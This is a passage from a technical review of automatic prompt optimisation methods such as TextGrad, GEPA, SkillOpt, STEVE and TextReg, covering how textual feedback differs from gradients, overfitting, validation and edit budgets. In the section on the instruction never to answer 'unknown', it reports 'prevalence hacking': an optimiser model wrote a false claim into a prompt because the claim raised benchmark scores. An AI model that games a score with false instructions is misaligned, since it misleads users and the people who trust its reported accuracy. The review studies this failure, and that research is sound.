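∇ stands for a model call that reads v, the text w produced from v, and the advice already written about w, and then explains how to improve v. ⋃ means that the software collects all the advice about v in a list, whereas the real chain rule adds numbers. A graph with n links needs at most n of these calls per round.

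Suppose one model call shortlists hotels for a traveller and a second call writes the plan from the shortlist. A judge reports that the plan is $400 over budget. TextGrad would work backwards as follows:

1. From the judge's report, a model advises that the plan should use a cheaper hotel.
2. The plan came from the shortlist, so the next call advises adding cheaper hotels to the shortlist.
3. The shortlist came from the first prompt, so another call advises that this prompt should ask for a range of prices.
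4. The optimiser model rewrites the first prompt with that advice.

The second prompt also receives advice, although it may not have caused the error. In real backpropagation, a parameter that has no effect on the loss gets a gradient of zero, but a language model asked to suggest an improvement will usually suggest one. *TextResNet* (2026) tries to fix this by instructing the optimiser model to ignore feedback that belongs to other components.

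Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested prompt optimisation by having GPT-4o write advice for GPT-3.5 Turbo over 12 rounds, with three examples in each. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words, and from 72.9% to 81.1% on school mathematics. The final mathematics prompt included instructions to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and recheck calculations, none of which is specific to a single problem.

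These experiments used ground truth both to evaluate each answer and to select prompts, since the software adopted a new prompt only if it scored better on a validation set. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used TextGrad without reference answers, but to revise individual answers rather than prompts. Three revisions, followed by a majority vote over all the versions, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 51.0% to 55.0%. The vote may explain part of that gain.

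### What the analogy leaves out

Prompt rewriting has no step size. Pryzant and colleagues leave the size of each edit to the language model, so an edit might adjust one phrase or, as in the child-grooming example, replace the task. TextGrad can give the optimiser model earlier versions of a prompt, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent, but this doesn't control the size of an edit either.

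Written feedback also has a direction only in a loose sense, as when a complaint that the coffee is too hot implies that it should be cooler. A numerical gradient has an exact opposite, and software can add or average two gradients. But if one traveller finds the plan too busy and another finds it too empty, the two complaints don't cancel out, and an optimiser model might write both into the prompt or choose one. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "textual gradients" for its own method but states explicitly that they are not derivatives or vectors.

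Most importantly, written feedback lacks a gradient's guarantee of improvement. If a loss is smooth and the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against the gradient always lowers the loss on that batch. In the numerical example, α = 1.5 would overshoot to θ = −1 and raise the loss to 16, but a smaller step would lower it. If a rewritten prompt turns out worse, there is no smaller version of the same edit to try. ProTeGi and TextGrad both compensate by scoring the new prompts, which requires a checker.

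Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, go further and argue that such methods have no smooth surface to follow. They took ten prompts for each of two agents and scored all 100 pairings in a grid. After removing each prompt's average effect, they found almost no correlation between neighbouring cells. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ten varied prompts have no natural order, so neighbouring cells need not hold similar prompts.

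### Training on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues tested the analogy by breaking parts of the process that ought to matter if it were true. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the tasks and wrote the prompts. They used three datasets:

- GPQA Diamond, with 198 science questions
- Web of Lies, with 120 puzzles about who is lying, in which each of three people can be truthful, lying or impossible to determine
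- Multistep Arithmetic, with 120 problems that use made-up operators

Each run used 30 training questions in ten batches of three. In half of the settings, the new prompt immediately replaced the old one, as in gradient descent, and Melcer and colleagues ran 30 trials of each setting. In the other half, the validated settings, the software wrote three versions of the prompt per batch, scored them on 50 other questions, and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt. These settings used far more tokens, so the team ran only five trials of each.

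The wrong-answer test put a false reference answer in the evaluation and kept it the same each time a question recurred. In GPQA, for example, the false answer was the option after the correct one. Another test left out the answers but still asked the model to suggest improvements, which is closest to the situation of a developer without a checker.

| Change to the normal procedure | Significant effect on test accuracy |
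|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | None on any dataset |
| No reference answers | Lower on Web of Lies, without validation |
| One call that rewrites the prompt directly, in place of the three gradient-like calls | Lower on Web of Lies, without validation |
| Rewording the prompt without any training examples | No better than the starting prompt |
| Asking a model to improve the prompt, without any training examples | Better than the starting prompt on GPQA and arithmetic |

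A network trained on consistently wrong answers would learn to give wrong answers, but the prompts written from wrong answers did not have this effect. In five of the 12 comparisons, they scored higher than the prompts written from correct answers, judging by the printed p-values.

Oddly, missing answers hurt on Web of Lies, but wrong answers did not. Melcer and colleagues do not explain the difference directly. A wrong answer may still show the optimiser model what a finished solution looks like, including that the three people usually get a definite yes or no. Without any answer, the model might treat "unknown" as an acceptable answer.

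Melcer and colleagues also optimised prompts with feedback from a critic, which is another language model. They tuned the critic's own prompt on the reference answers, much as DUET revises its grader. Wrong reference answers did not significantly lower accuracy here either.

### What the tests could have missed

A real drop can fail to reach statistical significance. Melcer and colleagues calculated their chance of detecting a large drop, defined as 0.8 standard deviations between trials. It was 79% for each comparison with 30 trials, but only 12% with five. The validated comparisons therefore provide very little evidence about whether wrong answers matter. By the same calculation, even 30 trials would give only about a 23% chance of detecting a drop half as large.

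The results make it unlikely that wrong answers had the severe effect the analogy predicts. If all four settings for a dataset had a large drop, the chance of detecting at least one was 96%. The smallest of the 12 p-values was 0.198, well above the threshold of 0.0125. But a moderate loss remains possible and could matter to a company that relies on the agent.

In one exploratory test on arithmetic, prompts from gradient-like training with wrong answers scored lower when the validation answers were wrong too (p = 0.024). This would fit the idea that a checker matters more for selection than for diagnosis. But it was one of several such tests, each with five trials, so it could easily be a fluke.

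Melcer and colleagues used only one model, which is now old, and no tasks with tools or conversations. An agent's feedback might contain far more that an optimiser model needs to interpret correctly.

### A hundred steps without overfitting

A network trained for long enough on 30 examples would memorise them. Melcer and colleagues ran the textual version of this training for ten epochs (100 steps), with five trials per dataset. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten epochs as after one. When the training answers were wrong, the prompts failed to reproduce them, although a prompt could easily have held all 30.

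By contrast, ProTeGi's test scores peaked after about three steps, and OPRO's prompts kept improving over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models write a fairly complex prompt at the first step, which leaves less to gain later. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so their experiment would not detect overfitting to a narrow range of tasks.

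### The instruction never to answer "unknown"

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a run with a critic that scored answers from 0 to 100. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, and the third had a clear effect on accuracy. It contained an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely and the false claim that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". In some puzzles, one person's honesty cannot be determined.

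They traced the instruction to a single batch in which the model had answered "unknown" to everything. For one puzzle, the critic claimed that all three people told the truth and gave a score of 0, but one of the three was actually indeterminate. The advice on the output generalised this into a claim that such puzzles have definite answers, and the advice on the prompt repeated it. The instruction first said to avoid concluding "unknown" prematurely, and two rounds later "avoid" had become "NEVER".

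The false instruction raised the score because "unknown" was rarely right and the model used it too often. Suppose 10 of 100 puzzles have an indeterminate answer and the model answers "unknown" on 40, including those 10. If the instruction leads it to solve 20 of the other 30, it gains 20 correct answers and loses the 10 for which "unknown" was right. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking. When the feedback contained the real answers, the optimiser model usually wrote a milder instruction, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". This instruction was more accurate, but the model solving the puzzles often still gave up early and scored lower than with the false one.

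A travel-planning agent could acquire a similar instruction. If a judge wrongly insists that every trip can fit its budget, the prompt may end up telling the agent never to report that no plan exists. This would help with the many trips where the agent gives up too soon, but a family whose budget is too small would get a plan it can't afford. A checker might not catch this, since the average score could still go up.

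### Why validation helped

Validation could help by rejecting edits that make the prompt worse, or by letting the software choose the best of several new prompts. Melcer and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations on Web of Lies, in a setting with a critic where validation had made a large difference. They ran 40 trials without validation and 15 trials each with one, two, three, four and five new prompts per batch.

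Validation gave no significant improvement with a single new version of the prompt (p = 0.44), when it could only reject bad edits. With five versions, accuracy was significantly higher than without validation (p = 0.0014). Accuracy tended to rise with the number of versions, although the correlation was weak. This suggests most of the benefit came from having more candidates. If the quality of new prompts varies randomly around an average, the best of five will be about 1.2 standard deviations above it.

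Melcer and colleagues point out a difficulty with this explanation. A run of 100 steps also produces 100 new prompts, yet accuracy soon stopped rising, so bad edits may have undone good ones in that experiment. More candidates help only if the software can identify the best one, and without a checker it has to rely on a judge's comparisons, as in SPO or UPA.

### Which edits need ground truth

Melcer and colleagues think that optimisation mostly improves the general format of answers and adds broad advice, such as to reason step by step or to stay within the length limit. It rarely uses an insight from a particular question. If they are right, edits that fix format and general method need little ground truth, while edits that state facts about the task may need much more. This claim about ground truth is an inference from their results, because they did not sort the edits by type or vary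 the number of correct answers.

Several results support the part about format. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* compared six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 49% of the 72 runs scored below the unoptimised prompt. Only one task had gains from all six methods, of up to 6.8 points. It required a structured evaluation in JSON, which the model could write but didn't by default. A program can detect invalid JSON without checking whether the content is right.

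Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, likewise conclude that prompt edits can fix formatting problems but not missing knowledge. On a set of very hard questions, GEPA's reflections produced rules such as conventions for writing chemical structures, but accuracy on new questions did not improve. These runs had reference answers, so having ground truth is not enough to make factual edits useful. A rule about one kind of molecule may be correct but apply to almost none of the test questions.

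Adding facts to a prompt can help when the same facts are needed repeatedly. On FiNER, where the same labels recur, ACE lost nearly all of its gain without reference answers. This is probably the best evidence that factual edits need a checker.

However, the line between format and facts is less clear than the inference suggests. In another of Yang and Li's experiments, GEPA raised GPT-6's score on a financial analysis task from 0.704 to 0.844. About a quarter of the gain (0.035) came from a section of the prompt that copied the checker's scoring rules, such as a required template for the summary. The template concerns format, but the optimiser model could learn it only from the checker's feedback. The test had only 20 examples, so the exact shares are uncertain.

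The instruction about "unknown" is also specific to the dataset. It reads like general advice to be persistent, but it works because "unknown" is rarely the correct answer there. That could also be why missing answers hurt most on Web of Lies.

General advice can do harm too. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed about 20,000 prompt revisions from three optimisation frameworks. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a 6.2-point gain in accuracy, and edits that added redundant information with a 6-point loss. Only these two of 60 associations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and they don't prove that the edits caused the changes. On mathematics, self-monitoring edits were associated with slightly lower accuracy, but the models already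 averaged 97%, so there was little room to improve.

### Feedback for several goals at once

The inference would be doubtful if general edits helped reliably or if plenty of ground truth made specific edits easy. In a partial test of this, *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) used a version of TextGrad to optimise a judge's prompt for scoring summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. The study had human scores for every summary, so the feedback was always based on ground truth.

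With numerical gradients, software can resolve conflicts between goals. Suppose one goal has the gradient g₁ = (3, 0) and another has g₂ = (−1, 1). Their product g₁ · g₂ is −3, so they conflict. Subtracting the conflicting part from g₁ gives

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) · g₂ = (3, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

A small step based on this gradient no longer harms the second goal. The same calculation can't be done for "make the coherence rubric more specific" and "simplify the fluency criteria", because sentences have no magnitude or angle.

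Darshan and Divekar had a language model rate how closely each piece of advice focused on a single criterion. The average was 9.0 out of 10 when a separate call wrote the advice for each criterion, and 3.7 when one call covered all four criteria. The optimiser model followed the advice closely in both cases, so vague advice led to vague edits. In six of ten settings with Qwen3 models, no optimised prompt beat the starting prompt, which only asked for a rating from 1 to 5.

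Specific instructions caused a different problem when combined. Darshan and Divekar took the best instruction for each of four criteria from separate runs and put them in one prompt. The average correlation with human scores fell from 0.305 to 0.220, below the starting prompt's 0.284. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction still had about four, and Darshan and Divekar suggest that the long one drew attention away from the short one.

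These results fit the claim that task-specific edits are hard to get right, and they show that having reference scores for every example doesn't solve the problem. They don't test whether general edits work without ground truth, because every setting had it. The study also used only one dataset and three runs per setting.

Results were better with stronger models. With DeepSeek v4, every setting improved on the starting prompt, even though joint advice on all four criteria was still about half as focused as separate advice on each. Separate advice, which one call then combined into a new prompt, raised the correlation from 0.390 to 0.429, and joint advice raised it from 0.379 to 0.418. Both gains were 0.039, so the less focused advice did no measurable harm in this comparison, perhaps because a stronger optimiser model can work out what to change from less precise instructions.

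## How optimised prompts overfit, and what limits it

An edit that fixes one failure can make the agent worse. Suppose the travel agent finds no flights from Seattle to San Francisco on one trip, and the optimiser model adds an instruction to drive between those two cities. This helps with that trip and perhaps one or two others, but it is bad advice whenever flights are available. A more general rule, to consider a car or another city whenever a search finds no flights, works for any route.

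A prompt can also get worse as it collects rules, even if every rule is correct. If each failure adds a reminder or an exception, the prompt eventually becomes a page of overlapping instructions, and an agent planning a weekend trip may follow a procedure that only a three-week tour needs.

In other cases the prompt never improved at all, and its higher score on the validation tasks was only luck.

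### Narrow rules and harder tasks

Fu and colleagues built TextReg to discourage narrow rules and unnecessary length. Their example comes from counting objects. A narrow rule says to count tomatoes as vegetables, and a broad one says to list every item before counting. They define the inefficiency of a prompt p as

I(p) = C(p) · (1 − s(p))

Here C is the prompt's length in tokens, and s is the average share of tasks to which its rules apply. I is 240 for a 300-token prompt whose rules apply to 20% of tasks, and 20 for a 100-token prompt whose rules apply to 80%. TextReg tries to keep I low but never calculates it, because nobody can measure s directly.

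Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on two kinds of puzzle with three objects. In one, the model works out the order of the objects from clues, and in the other it follows a series of swaps. They ran each optimiser four times and tested the resulting prompts on new puzzles with three, five and seven objects. The table gives accuracy in percent. The three-object figures come from the model that answered questions during tuning, and the five- and seven-object figures are averages over four other small models.

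| Test puzzles | Unoptimised prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, three objects | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Swaps, three objects | 84.5 | 89.8 | 86.0 |
| Ordering, five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 64.1 |

TextGrad's prompts did best on new puzzles of the kind they were tuned on, but did worse than unoptimised prompts on longer ordering puzzles. Over 12 steps in one test, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, while their accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens with 47.0% accuracy.

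This is compatible with Melcer and colleagues' finding that 100 steps of optimisation caused no overfitting, because they tested only new questions of the same kind. TextGrad also held up well on new three-object puzzles. Likewise, a travel-planning agent tuned on weekend trips could pass a test on new weekend trips and do badly on long ones.

Part of the loss in the table comes from switching models, though, because the harder puzzles were run on different models from the one used to tune the prompts. On seven-object swaps, Llama 3 8B scored 38.0% with TextGrad prompts tuned on another model and 47.6% with prompts tuned on Llama 3. TextReg still beat TextGrad in the second case, but its lead shrank from 10.3 points to 3.2.

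TextReg also used about twice as many model calls to write its prompts. TextGrad's average on the four harder tests rose from 53.3% to 57.9% when it used a similar number of calls, writing eight versions of the prompt per step and having a model pick one. TextReg averaged 60.2%, so the extra calls closed about two thirds of the gap.

### Repeated tuning on hard cases

Optimisers usually learn from failures, so a prompt can drift towards the hardest tasks. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that started at 74.1% accuracy and reached 88.9% after feedback on a failed question. After 12 steps on hard cases with no check on the edits, it had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and its accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. Instructions to list every object, sort them into categories and count only the valid ones may help with a difficult question, but they can confuse a model that only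 has to count apples.

One of their overlong prompts, for yes/no questions, told the model to define what counts as a project, with categories such as television specials and spinoffs. That instruction evidently came from a particular question. The prompt also told the model to compare several reliable sources and check its conclusion against a known correct answer, but the model was answering from memory and had neither.

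The average damage was much smaller than in the first example. Xu and colleagues removed the check from their own method and compared the results on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 76.3 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| Yes/no questions | 88.7 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| Counting objects | 77.9 | 92.2 | 95.7 |

These are averages of three runs on 100 questions each, so gaps of two or three points are not very reliable. The software returns whichever version scored best on a validation set, so a late decline need not affect the final prompt, whereas RePrompt has no such safeguard.

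### Several rules for one fault

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ESPO* that GEPA's prompts grow because its reflection model sees only about three tasks at a time, so it may write several rules for one fault. On a tweet sentiment task, GEPA's prompt had separate reminders about sarcasm, the word "but", negation, emoji, rhetorical questions and ambiguous cases. The shorter ESPO prompt told the model to interpret sarcasm and rhetorical questions by their intended meaning, and to treat phrases like "not bad" as positive. It scored 74.8%, compared with 68.6% for GEPA's.

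ESPO works in three stages:

1. A model reads all the training errors at once and sorts them into three to seven patterns.
2. The optimiser model writes new prompts in four ways: it corrects the cause of each pattern, merges overlapping rules without adding length, softens or removes rules that apply too often, and adds facts from the errors. Two more rounds combine and refine the best results.
3. The software draws 20 random samples from the 30 validation tasks, with repeats allowed, and keeps the prompt that wins most often. If two prompts tie, the shorter one wins.

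Across seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ESPO averaged 74.7% with prompts averaging 1,004 characters, while GEPA averaged 70.9% with prompts averaging 1,878. Liu and colleagues deliberately started from bad prompts, including one that told the model to refuse to answer, so the experiment is a better test of recovering from a bad prompt than of improving a decent one.

The third stage probably doesn't remove much noise. Resampling the same 30 tasks adds no new information about the prompts, and a prompt that was lucky on those tasks will tend to win most of the samples too. Liu and colleagues report 73.8% for ESPO with one sample and 74.8% with 20, a difference within the margin of error even on 500 test questions.

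### How large a lucky gain can be

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how much of a validation gain to expect from chance. If k new prompts are all exactly as good as the old one, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

n is the number of validation tasks, and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new and old prompts' scores. In one GEPA run, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 0.038, or 3.8 points. A simulation based on the actual scores gave a typical value of 2.6 points.

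The experiments used GEPA and SkillOpt on DeepSeek V4 Flash. SkillOpt edits a skill document instead of the main prompt. The benchmarks were HotpotQA and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All figures are in points.

| Optimiser and benchmark | Gain on validation tasks | Typical gain from luck (simulated) | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
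| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Only the one gain that clearly exceeded what luck could produce carried over to new tasks. But a large gain can also fail to carry over. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on HotpotQA validation tasks and lost 3.2 on new ones. Luck alone probably doesn't explain this. The skill may have fitted something peculiar to the validation questions, on which the unoptimised model scored about 20 points lower than on the test questions.

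The harmful SkillOpt edit in the table is another narrow rule, an instruction to include attached qualifiers. With it, a question about a town's population would get the answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This matched the reference answer for a few validation questions, but the test scoring penalised the extra words. The optimiser accepted the edit even though it had a ground-truth checker and a rule that the score must rise.

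GEPA did raise DeepSeek's score on MATH-500, but apparently not by improving its mathematics. Giummarra and colleagues examined the 18 problems that DeepSeek got right only with the new prompt. With the old prompt, it had not finished an answer to 12 of them, and had answered the other six correctly but in the wrong format. They found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty reasoning. This supports the earlier evidence that prompt edits improve format more easily than anything else.

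### One run is not enough

Running the same optimiser again can give a noticeably different result. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated their whole procedure on Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt wrote a different skill each time, scoring 81.8 and 78.9 on HotpotQA. The unoptimised prompt scored 82.2 both times. In Liu and colleagues' results, ESPO without resampling scored 70.6% in one experiment and 73.8% in another, apparently with the same settings. That difference is almost as large as ESPO's average lead over GEPA.

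When Dumitrescu and colleagues tested each prompt five times on AIME 2025, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 63.0% with the original prompt (95% interval 59.7 to 66.3) and 60.7% with GEPA's optimised prompt (56.7 to 63.3). A single test of each could easily have put GEPA ahead. These intervals appear to cover only repeated tests of a finished prompt, not the variation between optimiser runs.

### Benchmarks that the optimiser model already knows

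An optimiser model may also know a popular benchmark well enough to write a good prompt without learning anything from the feedback. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested this by hiding individual task records from ReAPO, so that the optimiser model saw only the total score after each round.

With GPT-5 as the optimiser model, removing the records made little difference on public benchmarks. On HotpotQA, for example, the score was 68.2% with the records and 66.8% without them. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a weaker optimiser model, removing them lowered the HotpotQA score from 68.5% to 39.3%.

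They then tried five tasks from company settings, again with GPT-5 writing the prompts. The records added less than a point on translating questions into database queries, a common task. On meeting management, which involves scheduling and detecting conflicts, the agent scored 71.1% with the records and 36.1% without, compared with 51.4% for the original prompt. Rewriting the prompt from GPT-5's general knowledge alone therefore made the agent much worse at that task. The original prompt did best on sorting customer-support requests.

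Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but Dumitrescu and colleagues did not measure it directly, and the company tasks may have had more unwritten rules. Either way, when a method appears to learn from chat histories on HotpotQA, its gain may come from what the optimiser model already knew.

### Summarising over a batch

RePrompt summarises a batch of chat histories before each edit so that one unusual task does not add a rule to the prompt, and it did best with ten tasks per batch. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version, in which the optimiser model reads failed and successful runs in separate small groups. The model uses the failures to propose corrections and the successes to propose what to preserve. It then merges the proposals and drops duplicates and any that are specific to one example.

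Separating failures from successes in a batch usually requires a checker, even though reading the batch does not, and the separation seems to matter. When Xu and colleagues had the optimiser model learn only from correct answers, accuracy on counting objects went from 77.9% to 76.1%. Learning from both right and wrong answers raised it to 87.1%, and learning only from wrong ones to 95.7%. Criticising a correct answer probably leads to more or less random edits. Without a checker, developers can still identify some failed runs from error messages, loops and complaints.

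### What the optimiser model should see

ESPO's first stage is based on the assumption that the optimiser model should be given every error. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) used 1,750 runs on nine tasks to test whether this is necessary. Depending on the run, each new prompt was an edit of either the original prompt or the best one so far. Yang and Shi also varied the feedback, from none to the first four failures or a summary of all failures grouped by pattern.

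Building on the best prompt so far mattered by far the most. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised average accuracy by about 24 points across seven tasks. An optimiser model that edited the best prompt and was given only four failures did 16 points better than one that was given a summary of every failure but always edited the original prompt.

Among runs that built on the best prompt, the summary gave a 17-point lead in the second round, which was gone by the fourth. Once the prompt contains a rule for one type of error, that error drops out of the list of failures, so the next four failures are of other types. Most of these tasks had hidden rules that could be learned only from feedback, and Yang and Shi acknowledge that this favours methods that collect rules over several rounds.

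Without scores, a developer can't identify the best prompt. They can still build on the latest one, as RePrompt does, but then bad edits accumulate along with good ones. This can happen even with a checker. In one of ReAPO's company tasks, about insurance claims, an early edit told the agent to answer in plain text, although the software only accepted answers through a submission tool. Every later version kept that instruction. On this task, ReAPO scored 80.2% and GEPA, which keeps several prompts in its pool, scored 90.3%.

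### Bans on copying task details

ReAPO's instructions discourage the optimiser model from copying training inputs, reference answers or reasoning into the prompt. RePrompt has a similar rule against including details of a single scenario. These rules need no checker because they are part of the optimiser model's instructions.

They can also remove something useful. One of Yang and Shi's tasks was to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. At first the optimiser model left the names out of the prompt, and accuracy was 37.2%. Adding one sentence that told it to copy facts from the feedback raised accuracy to 85.6%. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on a task about translation errors, where the prompt already listed all the possible answers.

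A sensible rule would be to copy a fact into the prompt only if most future tasks will need it. A support agent's prompt should include the names of the company's refund categories, for example, but not one customer's order number. An optimiser model can usually tell these kinds of fact apart without knowing whether any particular run succeeded.

### Edit budgets that shrink over time

SkillOpt limits how much a skill can change in one step. The optimiser model may only add, delete or replace individual passages, and it ranks its proposed edits by expected usefulness. The software then applies at most L of them at each step. By default, L starts high and falls along a cosine curve. For example, the limit might be eight edits at the start, when the skill is nearly empty, and two at the end, when a large change is more likely to erase something that works. Yang and colleagues compare this limit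 to the learning rate in neural-network training, which developers also tend to reduce over time.

An edit budget works without a checker because counting edits doesn't require judging whether the agent's answers are right. It also avoids some of the problems seen with RePrompt, such as rewritten prompts that lost their examples. Yang and colleagues report that limited edits did better than unrestricted rewriting, and that SkillOpt was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software tested. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.8% to 80.7%, compared with 73.6% for GEPA.

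However, SkillOpt combines the budget with a checker that accepts a new skill only if the validation score rises, and the finished skills contained only one to four accepted edits. In Giummarra and colleagues' runs, the budget was four edits per step over 20 steps, and the checker accepted one to three of the 20 proposed updates. Without the checker, up to 80 edits could have entered the skill, and the budget would not have stopped small mistakes among them from adding up.

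SkillOpt also gives the optimiser model a list of recent edits that the checker rejected, with how much each one lowered the score, so that the model doesn't propose them again. *TeleTune* (2026) does something similar for skills learned from logged failures, and both methods need scores to build their lists.

### Penalties on length and narrowness

A simple limit on prompt length does little for accuracy. When Liu and colleagues added one to GEPA, the average prompt shrank from 1,878 characters to 1,171, while average accuracy went from 70.9% to 71.0%. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 39.8%. A length limit saves money, but it doesn't help the optimiser model decide which rules to delete.

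TextReg also takes account of how narrow the rules are:

1. A model sorts each piece of criticism into one of three types: a general improvement, a patch for one case, or a matter of style. It passes on only the general improvements. It also sees a running list of earlier accepted rules and how often each has come up, and a frequent rule is more likely to count as general.
2. The optimiser model rewrites the prompt. If the new version is more than 20% longer, or if another model judges that its rules have become narrower, the software asks for a correction.
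3. The next rewrite includes an instruction to shorten the prompt, to generalise its rules, or both. If this conflicts with the feedback on the task, the feedback takes priority.

None of these steps uses scores, so a developer without a checker could adopt all of them. Fu and colleagues did not test that case, because they based their criticism on reference answers and the software compared prompts on validation questions. Without ground truth, the list of frequent rules could also mislead, because a judge that makes the same mistake on every task would make its bad advice look general.

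The penalties slightly reduce accuracy on familiar tasks. When Fu and colleagues removed the second step, accuracy on new puzzles of the original kind rose from 88.8% to 90.1%, while accuracy on harder puzzles fell. A company whose customers always book the same sort of trip might reasonably accept a few narrow rules.

### Rejecting edits that break solved cases

The check in STEVE compares what an edit fixes with what it breaks. At the start, the software sets aside training questions that the original prompt answers correctly. At each step it takes four questions that the current prompt gets wrong, writes three new prompts, and tests each on those four and on 20 of the solved questions. A new prompt's score is

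improvement − λ · regression, with λ = 1.5 + 0.1t

Improvement is the gain in accuracy on the hard questions, regression is the loss on the solved ones, and t is the number of steps so far. Suppose a new prompt solves one of the four hard questions and breaks two of the 20 solved ones. At the first step, it scores 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, and the software accepts it if neither of the other two new prompts scores higher. After ten steps, the same prompt would score 0.25 − 2.5 × 0.10 = 0, and the software would keep the old one. The check becomes stricter because later edits are more likely to fit a few unusual questions.

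With newer models, STEVE's improvement over TextGrad depended on the task. On difficult counting problems, STEVE raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 18% to 52%, compared with 44% for TextGrad. On school mathematics, where the model already scored 98%, and on programming, the differences were at most half a percentage point. The best settings are also hard to identify. On counting objects, Xu and colleagues got 92.0% when they tested edits on five solved questions, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. A larger sample should make the check more accurate, so this pattern is probably noise.

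This remedy needs a checker throughout, to determine which questions the original prompt solved, whether the hard questions are now right, and whether the solved ones still are. A travel company could approximate a checker by saving requests whose plans its staff approved, rerunning them after each edit to the prompt, and having a judge compare the new plans with the approved ones. The judge would catch a plan that no longer included a hotel, but it might also reject a plan that was different and equally good.

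One STEVE run on counting objects took 2,298 answers from the model under test. Chen and colleagues paid $300 to $800 for 180 TravelPlanner tasks, and at that rate 2,298 agent runs would cost roughly $3,800 to $10,200, not counting human review of the plans.
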